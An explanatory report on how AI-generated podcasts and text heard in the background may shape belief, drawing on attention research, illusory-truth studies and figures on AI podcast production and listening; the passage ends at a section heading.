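# AI-generated media in the background and its effects on belief

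## What it means to take in media passively

AI-generated media are text, sound and images made by a computer model rather than a person. People encounter much of this material without trying to judge it or learn from it, which is called passive exposure. Background exposure is passive exposure that happens while attention is mainly on another activity, such as driving, cooking or answering mail. Since the 1960s, advertising researchers and psychologists have studied how such exposure affects memory, liking and belief. Humans wrote and spoke nearly all of the material in their experiments, so how far the results apply to AI-generated media is a separate question.

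Suppose a woman is washing up while a podcast plays on her phone. A language model wrote the script, and the host's voice is synthetic speech, which is spoken audio that a computer model produces. During the episode, she hears the false claim that the nanoparticles in sunscreen are dangerous. *AI-Podcast Misinformation*, a study of 500 people, gave some participants an AI-generated podcast with false warnings about nanoparticles in sunscreen and gave others a misleading article. Both raised false beliefs by about the same amount. The study did not compare attentive listeners with busy ones, so it does not show how such a podcast would affect someone who is washing up.

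AI-generated media can contain falsehoods that nobody intended. In December 2025 The Washington Post released personalised podcasts with AI hosts, and within 48 hours its staff had found misattributed and invented quotes in them (Tani, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, 2025). The hosts also produced fake "ums" and pauses. In three earlier rounds of internal tests, between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed, though testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt (Tani, *‘Iterate through’*, 2025).

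For the sunscreen claim to change what the woman believes, several things have to happen in turn. She has to hear the words over the running tap and understand them as a statement about sunscreen, not just as a stretch of talk. She has to retain some trace of the statement after the episode ends, with or without source memory, which is memory of where the claim came from. She has to leave the claim unchallenged, both when she hears it and afterwards. Finally, the trace has to affect what she does or says, for example when she chooses a sunscreen at the pharmacy or a friend asks her about it. Distraction makes her less likely to hear, understand and remember the claim, but it also leaves her less capacity to object to it. Much of the research is essentially about which of these effects is stronger.

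### Krugman and learning without involvement

*The Impact of Television Advertising* (Krugman, 1965), a presidential address to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, makes the classic argument that inattentive audiences still learn something. By then most researchers thought that mass media persuade rather little. Yet television advertising had a well-documented economic effect, and viewers could match a great many campaign themes to the right brands, even though they hardly ever felt that a commercial had convinced them of anything.

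People who learn a list of nonsense syllables remember the first and last items best. Viewers who saw four commercials in a row showed the same pattern, and Krugman concluded that viewers learn commercials much as they learn nonsense, without involvement. By involvement Krugman meant the number of conscious "bridging experiences" per minute, or connections that viewers make between the message and their own lives, rather than attention or excitement. The memory pattern is weak evidence for this conclusion, since lists of meaningful words produce it too. The address's account of how influence might then work has held up better.

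When people are highly involved, ideas clash openly, opinions change and behaviour follows. With low involvement, repetition slowly shifts how people perceive a thing, the shift takes effect when they make a choice, and their attitude changes last. Krugman's example was a product that people see mainly as "reliable" and later mainly as "modern". They think it no less reliable than before, and perhaps no more modern, but "modern" now comes to mind first. Krugman declined to call this persuasion because that meant overcoming a resistant attitude, which someone with no view about nanoparticles, for example, doesn't have.

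Hawkins, Hoch and Meyers-Levy (2001), in *Low-Involvement Learning*, later studied advertising claims when people had little intention or opportunity to learn them. Belief in a claim rose with each exposure, by a smaller amount each time. Repeating claims about a lock's features, such as its resistance to picking, also raised belief in the general claim that the lock was secure, but did not raise belief in claims about its other features. If false claims have the same effect, a series of small claims about ingredients could leave a listener with a general sense that sunscreen is unsafe, even if no host ever said so.

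### Four levels of involvement

Krugman distinguished two kinds of involvement. In *Audience Involvement in Advertising* (1984), Greenwald and Leavitt proposed four and tied them to what psychologists then knew about attention. They opened with a married couple, both musicians, in a car with the radio on. The husband listens closely to an announcement about a soloist he admires and perhaps starts rearranging his week. He follows the next advertisement, for audio equipment the couple already own, but gives it no further thought. He half-listens to a soft-drink commercial he has heard twenty times. By the time an advertisement for a clothing sale comes on, the couple are talking again and neither takes it in.

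| Level | What the listener does | Lasting effect, as of 1984 | At the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preattention | Monitors sound for anything new or important | None firmly established | A voice is talking |
| Focal attention | Picks out one source and recognises its words | A sensory trace and, with repetition, some liking | She catches "sunscreen" |
| Comprehension | Assembles the words into a statement | Memory of the statement, hard to retrieve without a cue; some persuasion, stronger with repetition | She grasps that sunscreen may be dangerous |
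| Elaboration | Connects the statement with her own knowledge and plans | Durable memory, with agreement or counterargument | She thinks of the bottle upstairs and wonders who tested it |

Each level takes more attentional capacity than the one below it, and a person's capacity is limited. A listener moves up a level when she detects something that seems to matter, such as her own name. She moves down when the message proves familiar or trivial. Noise, fast speech or a foreign language can also keep her at a low level however hard she tries. Greenwald and Leavitt thought that when a person gives one message focal attention, a second message at the same moment will rarely get beyond preattention.

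But washing dishes takes little thought and involves no competing message, so on this account the woman at the sink probably drifts between focal attention and comprehension, with an occasional moment of elaboration. If she were writing an email instead, the podcast would mostly stay at preattention. Scrolling through a feed is harder to classify. People usually consider print the more involving medium because readers can dwell on text. But Greenwald and Leavitt pointed out that readers who flick through pages may miss the cue that would have made them stop, whereas radio listeners can miss it only by leaving the room or turning the sound down. Someone scrolling is in much the same position as those readers, giving most posts only preattention, comprehending the headlines that catch their eye, and elaborating on a few.

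The worrying level is comprehension without elaboration, where the listener has understood the false claim but has not argued with it. Mild distraction can produce this state. Krugman cited an experiment by the psychologists Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby in which fraternity members learned a spoken message better while watching an unrelated film than while watching the speaker. Krugman thought the film had lowered their resistance. Stronger distraction pushes people to lower levels, where they don't understand enough of the claim to believe it.

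Greenwald and Leavitt conceded that there was little evidence for their scheme's central assumption, that higher levels use more capacity, because the available techniques could measure only a person's total effort, not the share that went to one message. They also left open what happens at the lowest level. One experimenter had reported that people came to like melodies played to the ear they were ignoring, but nobody had yet replicated the result.

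### Liking, rating as true, and believing

If the podcast does affect the listener, the effect can appear in at least three ways, and writers on media effects often don't distinguish between them.

The woman may come to like the host's voice, the jingle or the name of the show more because she has encountered it before, which is the mere exposure effect. Or she may rate the sunscreen statement as truer because she has encountered it before, which is the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is processing fluency: familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition might also raise every sort of rating, and Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, point out that most experiments on illusory truth never check for this. They propose collecting ratings of importance, interest and sentiment alongside truth,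 to see whether repetition raises truth ratings more than the others. They tested this on four language models, not on people, and the results varied. Repetition specifically raised truth ratings in one model but raised all the ratings in another.

Belief requires more than either. Mikell and Powell (2025) argue in *Illusory implications* that rating a claim as more true does not amount to believing it, because beliefs imply other beliefs and guide decisions. Someone who believes it is sunny out will also believe it is daytime. If the woman believes the sunscreen claim, she should trust her pharmacist's advice on sunscreen a little less, and she may leave hers at home. If the claim only feels familiar, it may have little effect until she encounters it, or something like it, again. How much background exposure matters in practice depends heavily on whether it produces belief or only familiarity.

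### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence on repetition comes from a two-part procedure. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements, usually ones whose truth they are unlikely to know, and may also rate how interesting they are. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of both old and new statements. The illusory truth effect is the gap between the truth ratings of the old statements and those of the new ones.

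Researchers express the gap as an effect size, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. In an invented example, participants rate statements from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true). New statements average 3.0 and repeated ones 3.4, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings scatter, is 1.0. The effect size is (3.4 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.4. If the ratings scattered twice as widely, the same gap would give an effect size of 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 means that about 66% of the ratings for repeated statements are above the average for new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. An effect size of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of people changed their minds. The repeated statements still average below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so participants on the whole still lean towards "false". An effect of this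 size is realistic. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.37 across 182 studies.

This procedure differs from listening in the kitchen in two ways. First, people who read statements passively in a laboratory usually have nothing else to do, unless the experimenter gives them a second task to distract them. Their exposure is passive but not background, so the procedure probably overstates how much a busy listener takes in. Second, a quiz statement comes with no assurance that anyone means it, while a podcast host, synthetic or not, sounds like someone telling you something. Mikell and Powell note that being told something is ordinarily a reason to believe it, so in this respect the procedure probably understates the effect on a listener's beliefs.

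### What AI generation changes

The most obvious change is that podcasts now take less time and work to make. Gounder notes in *AI Health Podcasts Are Multiplying Faster Than Anyone Can Check Them* that tools such as Google's NotebookLM can turn an article into a polished-sounding episode in minutes. Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, appears able to research a podcast, voice it and host it on Meta's servers, according to Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026).

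AI-generated podcasts are cheap to make, so there are many of them. RadioInfo (2026) reported that on 30 April the Podcast Index, a podcast directory, marked 24.4% of the previous day's new shows as possibly AI-generated. But making many episodes does not guarantee listeners or income. Tani reported that Inception Point AI had made 200,000 episodes with more than 100 AI personalities by late 2025. By September 2026, its network had shrunk to 300 active shows and the company had given up trying to earn money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026).

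A less obvious change is that one producer can now have a hundred hosts make the same claim, each with its own name and manner. A listener who hears four of them may suppose that four people independently believe it. The standard experiment was not designed to test this. It typically repeats a statement once, often in identical words, according to a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 366 effects that Ye and colleagues pooled, 350 came from word-for-word repetition. The other 16 came from paraphrases and were no smaller, which gives some reason to think that a paraphrase from another host would increase belief as much.

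A listener has the same hours in the day and the same limited memory and attention whether ten shows are available or ten million. A running tap can drown out a synthetic voice just as it can a human one. Suppose she hears the sunscreen claim from ten hosts, and each time her mind is entirely on something else. On Greenwald and Leavitt's account, all ten exposures were at a level of attention where they could find no established lasting effect of even a single exposure.

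## How much AI-generated speech and text people take in as background

Background AI-generated speech can affect beliefs only if it reaches someone, but most of the striking figures about AI podcasts measure how many shows and episodes are produced, and few measure how much people listen. A large number of shows can have a very small audience, because each new show competes for listeners with every existing one.

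### Counting new shows

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Podcast Index, a directory that recorded 10,871 new podcast feeds over nine days in spring 2026. Of these, 4,243, or 39%, had signs of being AI-generated. A feed is the file that a podcast app checks for new episodes, and each show has one. Landymore's *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop* took these numbers from a Bloomberg report.

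The AI share of new podcasts varies a lot from day to day. In mid-April, Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* reported that the index had marked 45.7% of the previous day's new shows as possibly AI-made and 44.6% as "likely legitimate". Two weeks later the AI share was 24.4%, according to RadioInfo, with another 14.7% marked as suspected spam or gambling. The daily total also depends on when one looks. RadioInfo counted 2,159 new feeds, while *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* (2026) gives 1,387 for 29 to 30 April. The nine-day figure is the better guide because it smooths out some of this variation.

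The index uses AI to spot AI-made shows, and any such detector will miss some of them and wrongly flag some human-made ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new feeds, 200 are AI-made. If the detector catches 90% of those (180) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800 (80), the measured share is 26% instead of 20%. If it caught only half of the AI-made feeds, the measured share would be 18%. Some shows are also hard to classify. One RadioInfo reader described a friend who makes podcasts from AI-assisted scripts and a sample of his own voice.

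Counting feeds also hides how much each show publishes. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* describes The Daily News Now!, a network of at least 433 shows, most of them with a local or topical news theme. The network put out more than 350,000 episodes in about a month in early 2026, but a count of new feeds would include each show only once. A network producing 11,000 episodes a day would account for about a sixth of the monthly total in PodSubs' *Livewire counts about 2.0 million new podcast episodes in October 2026* (2026).

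AI audio varies in accuracy, so a large supply of it does not necessarily mean a large supply of falsehoods. One of the network's shows, Durham News Today, released an episode about a student pole vaulter 17 minutes after the Duke University student newspaper published an article about her. The synthetic host repeated almost all of the article's facts, often in the same order. That may be plagiarism, as a Duke journalism professor told Indicator, but a listener would have learned roughly what the newspaper's readers learned. Another network, Beatline, makes shows about sports teams and has factual errors and mispronounced names in almost every episode, according to Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026).

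### How Inception Point AI made its shows

Inception Point AI accounted for much of the spring count. It released 325 new shows on one day in mid-April, almost a fifth of all new shows that day. On the day RadioInfo checked, it released 269, or 12%. If the index flagged all 269, the company made about half of that day's suspected AI shows. It has since cut back so much that the spring figures may not describe the end of the year well. Podnews reported that the company now calls itself Liquid Studios and describes its business as transforming existing content.

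At the company's peak, AI models scanned the internet for subjects and gave the staff of eight a list of ideas, according to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025). An employee chose an idea and paired it with a host personality that had an invented backstory and flaws. The system then generated an episode in about an hour for around $1.

The company did not require anyone to listen to an episode before its release. It avoided subjects that it thought its models would handle badly, and it used several language models to check scripts for invented facts. Employees listened to episodes on hard news and politics, including those on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, but they could not have listened to every episode. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* reported that the company had four content staff. A reporter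 at Indicator listened to 19 episodes in 202 minutes, or about 11 minutes each. At that length, a week's output would run to more than 500 hours, while four people would work perhaps 160 hours.

The chief executive, Jeanine Wright, told Podnews in 2025 that health and wellness episodes were an exception and that somebody listened to them before release. In April 2026 the company added twenty wellness shows in less than 75 minutes, on subjects including vaccinations, panic attacks and gambling addiction. Someone may have reviewed them all beforehand. But in the same week, the company released a Spanish-language biography of the writer Julio Cortázar in which an AI tool repeatedly asks for clarification in English. The previous episode ended with the words "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that". It seems very unlikely that anybody had listened to either episode before release.

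The company could be careless because it needed so few listeners. With automated advertising, an episode could turn a profit after about 20 people had played it, which implies roughly five cents of revenue per listener. Quartz describes such shows as built for search rather than for an audience. Some hosting companies have since made the business harder. Landymore reports that RSS.com withholds automated advertisements from a new show until it has a paid subscription and at least ten listeners in the past month. Beatline's creator has found no host that will pay for advertising and asks for donations instead. The network still makes more than 2,000 podcasts a day, at an apparent cost of five cents, so a lack of income is not enough to stop production.

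### From episodes to listeners

Dividing downloads by episodes gives a rough idea of how many people hear all this. TheWrap credited Inception Point AI with 12 million downloads over the lifetime of its network and with 175,000 episodes:

12,000,000 / 175,000 ≈ 69 downloads per episode

Beatline had 158,208 downloads in 30 days. If it made 2,000 episodes on each of those days, it made 60,000 in all:

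158,208 / 60,000 ≈ 2.6 downloads per episode

Even 2.6 is generous, since some of those downloads must have been of older episodes. 

Beatline's share of new podcast episodes is about a hundred times its share of listening. Its 60,000 episodes are equal to about 3% of the 2.0 million that appeared in October. Radio Ink's *Edison* (2026) reports that roughly 130 million Americans consume a podcast in a given week. If each of them played one episode a week, they would play about 557 million episodes in 30 days. Beatline's downloads come to less than 0.03% of that. The real gap is wider, because many people play more than one episode a week and people outside the United States listen too.

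The same arithmetic gives a range for AI podcasts as a whole. If 39% of a month's new episodes were AI-made, matching the AI share of new feeds in spring, that would be 780,000 episodes. They would get about 2 million downloads at Beatline's rate, or 0.4% of the 557 million, and about 54 million at Inception Point AI's rate, or just under 10%. The true figure is probably well below the upper end, for the reasons just given, but this is only a rough estimate based on two networks.

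A download also doesn't mean that someone listened. Apps fetch episodes that nobody plays, and RadioInfo points out that some AI services "listen" to podcasts with no human present. In November 2026, Podnews' *For 18-34s, time with podcasts nears time with radio* reported that downloads by software disguised as a web browser had more than doubled in a month.

A few AI-made shows draw far larger audiences than the average. The data entrepreneur Adam Levy used AI to generate a podcast about Jeffrey Epstein from millions of source documents, and it has passed 2 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *'Podslop' is a real and growing problem*. That is more than twelve times as many downloads as all of Beatline had in a month. The Thieves Guild, a fantasy drama with AI voices, has reached a million downloads. A typical listener is therefore much more likely to hear synthetic speech on a popular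 show than on one of the thousands of less popular ones in the directories, so the effect on belief depends on how accurate those few popular shows are.

The survey firm Edison Research reported in *Is AI the Newest Talent in Podcast Narration?* (2025) that 22% of weekly podcast consumers in the United States had ever heard a podcast with an AI-generated narrator. This figure includes people who switched off after a minute as well as regular listeners. The firm had no earlier figure for comparison but thought the number had probably grown dramatically over the year.

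Sounds Profitable's newer survey of 5,473 American adults, *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026), found that 55% had encountered fully AI-generated content in at least one medium they use. Among podcast consumers, the figure was 64%. These results do not show a rise from 22%, because the question covered every medium, and a person who had seen one AI-generated video could answer yes.

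### How much speech people hear, and where

Whatever its share today, AI-made audio could one day fill a large amount of listening time. Americans aged 13 and over spend an average of 3 hours and 57 minutes a day listening to audio, according to Edison Research's *Weekly Podcast Consumers Are Just as Likely to Watch as to Listen* (2026). Speech makes up a quarter of audio time, according to the firm's *Podcasts Lead AM/FM in Spoken-Word Listening, Marking a First* (2026). In the last three months of 2025, podcasts accounted for 40% of speech listening and AM/FM radio for 39%. Ten years earlier, radio had 75% and podcasts 10%.

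| Audio | Share | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| All audio | | 237 |
| Speech | 25% of all audio | about 59 |
| Podcasts | 40% of speech | about 24 |
| Spoken-word radio | 39% of speech | about 23 |

These averages include people who hear no podcasts, and they combine figures from two adjacent quarters. Younger people favour podcasts more. Those aged 13 to 34 spend 53% of their spoken-word listening time on podcasts and 23% on radio, according to Barrett Media's *Edison Research* (2026). But more American adults get news at least sometimes from radio (44%) than from podcasts (32%), according to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* (2026).

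Americans spend 61% of their ad-supported audio time on radio and 21% on podcasts, according to Nielsen figures reported by Podnews. Much of the radio time is music, with presenters and commercials in between. News, talk and sports stations together get about 17% of radio listening (Talkers, 2026). In Australia, 77% of people listen to radio in a given week and 45% consume a podcast, according to WorldDAB's *Growth in podcast and DAB+ listening worldwide* (2026).

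Podcasts and radio would spread synthetic speech in different ways. A new AI podcast starts with no audience, and most never gain one. A synthetic presenter that took over a regular radio programme would reach its existing audience on the first day, including many people who had the radio on for the music or the traffic news. The Podcast Index covers only podcasts, so its counts would miss such a change.

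Radio is also the medium that people hear most in the car. They spend 1 hour and 4 minutes a day listening to audio there, more than a quarter of their total audio time, according to PodSubs' *EV drivers give podcasts twice the in-car audio share, Edison Research finds* (2026). AM/FM radio makes up 53% of that time and podcasts only 6%, or just under 4 minutes, which leaves about 20 of the 24 daily podcast minutes for other places. This fits the view of Westwood One, a radio company, that people consume podcasts mainly at home (reported in PodSubs' *Cumulus and Westwood One study puts podcasts at 9 percent*, 2026). The company sells radio advertising and has an interest in making podcasts look weak in the car, but the data are Edison's.

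Listening while driving is almost by definition background exposure, at least for the driver. "At home" is less informative, because a person at home may be cooking, working, lying in bed or just listening. The TechRadar writer David Nield plays podcasts while driving, walking, doing housework and dozing off. He is only one listener, but these activities leave very different amounts of attention for the podcast. On Greenwald and Leavitt's account, a person walking a familiar route could comprehend most of what a host says, while a person falling asleep would drop through the levels until they heard the voice only as sound.

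In the third quarter of 2025, 82% of weekly podcast consumers in the United States watched video podcasts and 78% listened to audio-only ones, so most did both. Watching suggests more attention than listening during chores, although many videos play while nobody is looking at the screen. AI-generated material is spreading in online video as well. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is Drowning Out Human YouTubers* describes AI-made "Boring History" videos that make it harder to find history videos that people spent months researching and editing.

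### Whether listeners notice

Every survey of exposure misses the synthetic voices that people did not recognise. Someone who took an AI host for a human would answer "no" to Edison's question. The 22% could also include people who mistook a flat-sounding human reader for a machine, but missed cases are likely to become the larger error as synthetic voices improve.

Sounds Profitable asked people how they identify AI-generated content. The most common answer was by how it looks or sounds (56%), followed by explicit labels (46%). These answers cover only the content people recognized, so they do not measure how often people miss it. In the same survey, 35% of those who had encountered AI-generated content were surprised by the most recent instance, perhaps because they noticed it late or did not expect it there.

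People who listened deliberately noticed several cues that the audio was AI-generated. The Indicator reporter heard startling groans, words repeated at random and sentences that made no sense. TheWrap noted that nearly every Inception Point AI host spoke in the same monotonous rhythm and hardly paused between sections. RadioInfo's reviewer, who played an episode about depression, noticed that the host never took a breath, but still found the voice "reasonably human sounding, if you don't listen too closely". Landymore says much the same about AI voices in general.

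People who hear speech in the background are not listening closely. Someone washing up might still notice a loud groan, but missing breaths and an even rhythm are subtler, and only a person following the meaning would notice a nonsensical sentence. A busy listener therefore probably recognises fewer synthetic voices than these reviewers did. However, none of the reviewers took a blind test, in which listeners aren't told which voices are human and which are synthetic, so their reports cannot show how large the difference is.

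Listeners can sometimes tell that AI made a show from its content before they notice anything about the voice. Bill Adair, the Duke professor, came across Durham News Today while looking for a podcast by the pole vaulter, who was in his class on AI and journalism. He first assumed that a local entrepreneur had started a podcast about his town. He concluded that AI had made it only after he listened and saw the odd mix of stories. Adair had a professional interest in the question and was looking at the list of episodes, unlike a person who lets one episode run into the next in the kitchen.

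Listeners can learn from an announcement that a show's host is AI-generated, if they hear it. TheWrap reported that all Inception Point AI hosts disclose that they are AI at the start of each episode, but Podnews had found a knitting show with no disclosure, whose reviewers had worked out for themselves that it was AI-generated. None of Beatline's shows disclose the use of AI. Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube did not require creators to disclose it when TheWrap published its article in late 2025.

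Whether listeners notice a synthetic voice matters partly because many people object to AI hosts. In the Sounds Profitable survey, 51% of adults found AI-generated podcast hosts unacceptable and 22% found them acceptable, though acceptance was higher among monthly podcast consumers, at 29%. People who object and recognise a synthetic voice can switch it off, which would leave mostly listeners who don't mind or haven't noticed. If so, counts of recognised exposure would miss many of the people most likely to hear a false claim without questioning it.

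### AI-generated text in passing

Written text is harder to count than audio because it has no equivalent of a download. When a person scrolls past an AI-written post, nothing records whether they took in its headline. The 55% in the Sounds Profitable survey includes text, but only text that people recognised as AI-generated, and text lacks the audio cues, such as groans or missing breaths, that help people recognise AI speech.

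Figures on chatbot use are easier to find than figures on passive exposure, but they measure something different. Pew Research Center found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information and 19% had used them to get news. A teenager who asks a chatbot a question is usually paying attention to the answer. Passive exposure occurs when AI text appears next to what a person wanted, such as a summary she skims on her way to a link or a post between two messages from friends.

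Deliberate use of a chatbot can still determine what someone later hears in the background. In the Sounds Profitable survey, 30% of podcast consumers had used an AI assistant to find a podcast, and 18% had found one they still consume. Someone who asks for a show about skin care may read the recommendation carefully, subscribe, and then hear the show only while washing dishes. Few people regularly use AI assistants to find podcasts, though. When asked how they plan to find their next podcast, 8% of consumers named AI assistants and 55% named YouTube.

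## How repetition makes a statement seem true

A listener who hears a claim about sunscreen on one podcast may come across it again on another show, in a headline or in a friend's remark. Psychologists have known since 1977 that this repetition can make a claim seem more true. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. For example, one true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials, when it is in fact a rodent.

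The students came back two weeks later, and again two weeks after that. Each list mixed statements they had already rated with new ones. From session to session, the students grew more confident that the repeated statements were true, including the false ones. Their ratings of statements that appeared only once did not change, so they had not simply become more willing to rate any statement as true. The study may have understated the effect, because the students also judged truth at the first session, which later research suggests weakens it.

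### The size of the effect

The effect size of 0.37 that Ye and colleagues report comes from studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. The less precise studies, mostly small ones, tended to report larger effects, which usually happens when small studies that find nothing stay unpublished. An earlier review had also found significant results in 96% of studies on the illusory truth effect, a suspiciously high share. Averaging the results could therefore overstate the effect, so Ye and colleagues modelled how the effects grew as precision fell and used the pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.30 to 0.44.

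One way to picture 0.37 is to draw one rating of a repeated statement and one of a new statement at random. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the repeated statement has the higher rating is

Φ(0.37 / √2) = Φ(0.26) ≈ 0.60

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. So the repeated statement wins about 60% of the time, against 50% if repetition did nothing. For a single statement the advantage is probably smaller still. Researchers often calculate the standard deviation from each participant's average over many statements, and averages vary less than single ratings do.

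The effects also vary widely around the average. Ye and colleagues estimated variances within and between studies that total about 0.20, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.37, about a fifth of them are below zero. Some of these come from experiments that marked statements as false during the exposure phase.

| Type of experiment | Effect size (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
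|---|---|---|---|
| Written statements | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 257 |
| Spoken statements | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 62 |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Paraphrase | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Test straight after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
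| Test minutes to a day later | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Test two days to a week later | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |

For synthetic speech, the most important comparison is between spoken and written statements. The effect of repetition is slightly smaller for spoken statements, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues did not compare human voices with synthetic ones. They also excluded from this comparison 25 effects from experiments that changed medium between the two phases. Such changes are common in ordinary life, as when someone hears a claim about sunscreen and later reads it on a website.

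Repetition did less to make headlines seem true than it did for plain statements, even after Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments. They suggest this is because researchers who study headlines often don't select ones of uncertain truth, and because the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard. A podcast host who mentions nanoparticles while chatting about holidays gives no such warning, so the figure for plain statements may be the better guide to podcasts.

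The estimated effect of repetition is larger for paraphrases than for identical wording, but the difference may be due to chance. Even an equal effect would matter, because a language model can reword a claim many times at almost no cost.

The effect was still above zero after more than a week, and with other features held constant it was smaller on the same day than later in the same week, so it does not fade steadily with time. The rows in the table come from different experiments with different materials, which makes them a poor guide to how one person's memory changes. But they suggest that a claim can still seem a little truer a week after someone hears it.

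The evidence is also limited because 361 of the 366 effects come from experiments in which each participant judged both old and new statements, so the familiar ones stood out. The other five come from experiments in which one group judged old statements and another judged new ones. Those five average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to tell whether the effect depends on familiar statements standing out. The effect might be smaller than the usual experiment suggests when a person meets a single claim again with nothing unfamiliar beside it.

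### Fluency and reference

According to the fluency account, the woman finds the sunscreen claim easier to take in when she encounters it again a week later because a trace of it remains in her memory. She notices the ease but not its cause. In her experience, statements that were easy to take in have more often been true, so she rates the claim as more likely to be true than she otherwise would.

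If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even the first time someone encounters it. Experimenters have found this with rhyming statements and with statements printed in easily legible colours. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, mention the same result for speech that is easy to understand. A clear synthetic voice might therefore make a claim slightly more credible, and a voice that stumbles over names might make it less credible. The account also implies that people could learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants came to make this association, and repetition then made statements seem less true to them.

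According to Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, the words in a statement call up concepts in memory, and people judge the statement true when it calls up many concepts that fit together. Some concepts, such as "student" and "teacher", are already strongly linked, unlike "sailor" and "secretary". Hearing the sunscreen claim links "nanoparticles", "sunscreen" and "danger", so when people hear it again, the three concepts fit together better and the claim seems truer. The claim is also easier to process, so fluency may simply be one result of a well-connected memory, which makes the two accounts compatible.

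The fluency and referential accounts differ most clearly when the second statement contradicts the first. Suppose the woman later hears that the nanoparticles in sunscreen are harmless. If only fluency mattered, this statement should also seem truer to her, because most of its words are familiar. On the referential account it should not, because "harmless" conflicts with the link she has formed. Ye and colleagues excluded experiments with contradictory repetitions, so their average can't show which account is right. Both accounts can explain why paraphrases seem truer, as long as fluency includes the ease of grasping a meaning as well as recognising words.

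Longer exposure may also strengthen the effect. Statements shown for more than five seconds produced larger effects than those shown more briefly, though the difference was not significant in one of Ye and colleagues' checks. Either account could explain this, since extra time lets people take in the words more fully and connect more concepts. Unlike readers, who can dwell on a sentence, podcast listeners usually hear it once, at the host's pace.

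### What further repetitions add

Ye and colleagues left out experiments that showed a statement more than once before the test phase, so 0.37 is the effect of a single earlier encounter. Hassan and Barber tested the effect of more repetitions. In their first experiment, participants rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. Each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times, for four seconds each time, during a session of almost an hour. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The second experiment used fewer statements but showed some of them 27 times.

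| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In each experiment, a single exposure produced about half of the largest gain. Nine exposures produced a gain of 1.14 points, compared with 1.23 for 27 exposures, and the differences beyond nine were too small to distinguish from chance. The samples were small, at 51 and 57 people, and many who started did not return for the second session, but in both experiments the gains rose quickly at first and then leveled off.

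Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each further exposure adds less than the one before. A logarithm fitted their data better than a straight line did, but the real curve levels off much sooner than a logarithm would. In the second experiment, one exposure raised truth ratings by 0.62 points. If ratings rose with the logarithm of exposures from the first one onwards, 27 exposures would raise them by almost 3 points, putting the average above 6.6 on a scale that ends at 6.

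A producer who makes thousands of episodes can shift belief more by reaching new listeners than by repeating a claim to the same ones. Going by the second experiment, ten people who each hear a claim once would move by a combined 6.2 points, while one person who hears it nine times would move by about 1.1. But most AI-made episodes have so few listeners that making more of them may neither reach new people nor repeat the claim to the same ones.

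Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber discuss an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition by itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A podcast host who makes the same point seven times in one episode is more likely to arouse suspicion than seven hosts who each make it once.

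### Whether knowledge protects people

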